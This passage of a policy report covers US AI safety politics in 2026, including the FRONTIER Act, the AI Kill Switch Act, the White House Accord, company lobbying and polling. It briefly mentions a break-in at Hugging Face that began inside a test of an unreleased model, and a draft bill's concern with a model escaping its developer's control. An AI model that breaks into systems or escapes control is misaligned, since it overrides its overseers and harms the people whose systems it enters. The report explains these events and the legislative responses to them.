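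The FRONTIER Act is a good current test of this argument. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published in the opinion newsletter amuseonx, raises the concern that the bill would favor established companies. It also cites a *Washington Examiner* report that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the bill's provisions.

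The heaviest duty, continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company trying to shut out start-ups would hardly ask for those thresholds. The newsletter's author acknowledges this and worries instead that too few assessors will qualify for developers to get appointments. That could happen, but the largest companies would face the same delays.

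A more obvious reason for AI companies to want a federal law is that it could replace state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for a single national rulebook with hype about AI's economic benefits, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

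The industry has had little success with this request. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 the trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### Safety and the race with China

Opponents of strict rules talk about China more often than about start-ups. In December 2025 Trump made it national policy to seek "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" framework (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026). In May 2026 he called off signing an order on frontier models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

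The abandoned draft of Trump's AI cybersecurity order would have asked companies to let the government examine their most powerful models 90 days before release. Industry figures and Sacks lobbied against it, and some industry officials wanted to cut the period to as little as 14 days, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. The final version, on 2 June, asked for "up to" 30 days and let companies help decide which models it covered. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

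Also in June, the same administration took a much tougher approach, imposing export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of both parties asked what the legal basis was, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month.

Some politicians appeal to both safety and American leadership in AI. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" and keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

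Business interests complicate the talk of a race with China. Huang complained that Americans' distrust of AI helps China, but he also spent months lobbying the administration to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. Trump's officials agreed in December 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Fear of China may therefore lead Congress to pass a binding law on AI hardware before it passes one on AI models in response to warnings of extinction.

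China's position does not quite fit the argument either. Fabian and Parker report in *Trump-Xi summit goes big on pomp, but key US-China deals remain elusive* that President Xi Jinping urged Trump to cooperate on keeping AI "under human control" at a summit in Washington in late September. A proposed line of communication on AI had not materialized by the end of the first day. Xi's remark committed him to nothing, so it doesn't show that China would slow down, but it makes Sanders's call for a treaty a little more plausible.

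Most Americans choose safety when pollsters ask them to weigh it against staying ahead of other countries. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, they did so by 73 to 23 percent. That question did not mention China, but the earlier Fox News poll, which did, found much the same preference. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent also said slowing down would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Neither poll described the possible consequences of falling behind, which politicians who talk about the race would stress in a campaign.

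### Washington after Coxon's posts

Members of Congress reacted to Coxon's warning within two days, some in stronger language than his. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios. Representative Don Beyer wanted Congress to regulate "swiftly". Even Senator Ted Cruz, one of the most vocal advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails. Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centers, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

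Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the moment to promote the AI Kill Switch Act. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

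However, the bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to other people. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Trump had dismissed the predictions of doom, and on 19 September he promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". He blamed Democrats for the rising concern. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The House was in recess until November, so Congress had no realistic chance to pass a safety law before the election.

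In the meantime, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on its own on 25 September, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, and four customers had already filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

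### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump's main response was an agreement that the industry largely wrote. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Semafor, it began when Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi and discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the big companies could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives, whom Huang helped recruit.

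Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang had been prominent in warning about AI. Zuckerberg's company had stayed out of the 2023 extinction statement, and Huang had spent much of the year attacking doomers. The warnings helped create pressure for a response, but these two executives, who had little sympathy for the warnings, did much to shape that response.

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Other guests at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Alex Karp, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

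The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. Each company would also have an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The one-page text says governments might turn these steps into law "over time".

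The accord is not legally enforceable. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally" binding and, when asked why the rules were not tougher, answered that the chief executives "love" America. The accord resembles the Biden administration's 2023 commitments in form, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out, although the models are now far more powerful.

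On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers correspondence and other non-statutory documents, so it does not change existing laws or past regulations. The White House said the new term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", which puts a hype message into official vocabulary. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53 percent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent the new name.

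The change could also confuse the debate about extinction. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, which does not yet exist, but under the government's new terminology his proposal would sound like a ban on every chatbot.

In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The companies said they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have board committees review compliance by that January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies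 still set the standards themselves.

### What companies said and what they asked for

Companies that lobby the federal government must report what they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took. An entry for the FRONTIER Act could mean that a company wanted it passed, weakened or defeated. Draft bills, lawsuits and public positions therefore reveal more about what a company wants.

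In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, as described in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if it created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The cause would have to be a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

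The draft would also override some state AI laws, including SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models. Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that it could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law.

Ten days after Politico's report, Anthropic filed papers for its planned sale of shares, warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also mentioned proposed laws that could nationalize frontier AI systems or require their shutdown. Companies have to list every serious risk in such documents, so this warning is less striking there than it would be in a speech. But it still contrasts with the draft bill. A court would probably not call a danger like the one Hubinger described "imminent".

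The draft did include mandatory outside evaluation, which Amodei had publicly proposed in June, so Anthropic's lobbying did not contradict all of its public statements. Critics could hold the company to its public reputation for caution, and after their criticism, the head of its federal affairs team said that the company would update the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

Musk's record is more mixed. He has warned about AI for years and endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but his company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety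 and testing requirements". The original act was mainly about discrimination by AI systems, so Musk could oppose it and still sincerely fear a superintelligence. But the case is a strong example for critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

OpenAI's public and private positions look closer together, at least on the FRONTIER Act. Altman has called for government guardrails, and the company's lobbyists reportedly back some of the bill's provisions. But its president, Brockman, helped fund the campaign network that tried to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote one of the strictest state AI laws.

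Large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They disagree more about whether states may go further than Congress and when a government may stop a model.

### Promises and binding law

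The table shows the main measures on the safety of advanced models, with their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' commitments to the Biden administration | July and September 2023 | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Binding state law |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Binding state law |
| Trump's order on frontier models | June 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
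| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Bill in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Bill in a House committee |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Voluntary |

At the federal level, the warnings have so far led only to promises. States passed the binding laws before the Hugging Face break-in, and on 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two more, which set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors. The signing came the day after Coxon's posts, too soon for the posts to have caused it. Earlier warnings may have influenced the state laws, but California and New York have also regulated many other parts of the technology industry.

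Congress moves slowly, and none of the eleven AI bills that cleared a House committee in July had reached the floor by mid-September. But the warnings have begun to affect the bills lawmakers write. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the danger that Anthropic raised in June and Amodei stressed in September. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of November. Beyer co-chairs a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties.

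Foreign governments have also favored statements. In September, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

American voters want more than the accord requires. It provides for independent auditors, but each company hires its own and faces no penalty under the accord for ignoring them. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, including 74 percent who thought it very important. The question about safety standards did not mention costs such as higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI, so support might fall in a real debate, but it could fall a long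 way and still be a majority.

Politicians could leave that demand unmet partly because so few people voted on AI. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January have promised hearings and investigations, but passing a law will be harder. Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The Cato Institute expects the debate to stall in Washington and states to act instead. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He opposes the three-year limit on state laws that some in Congress have proposed because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).
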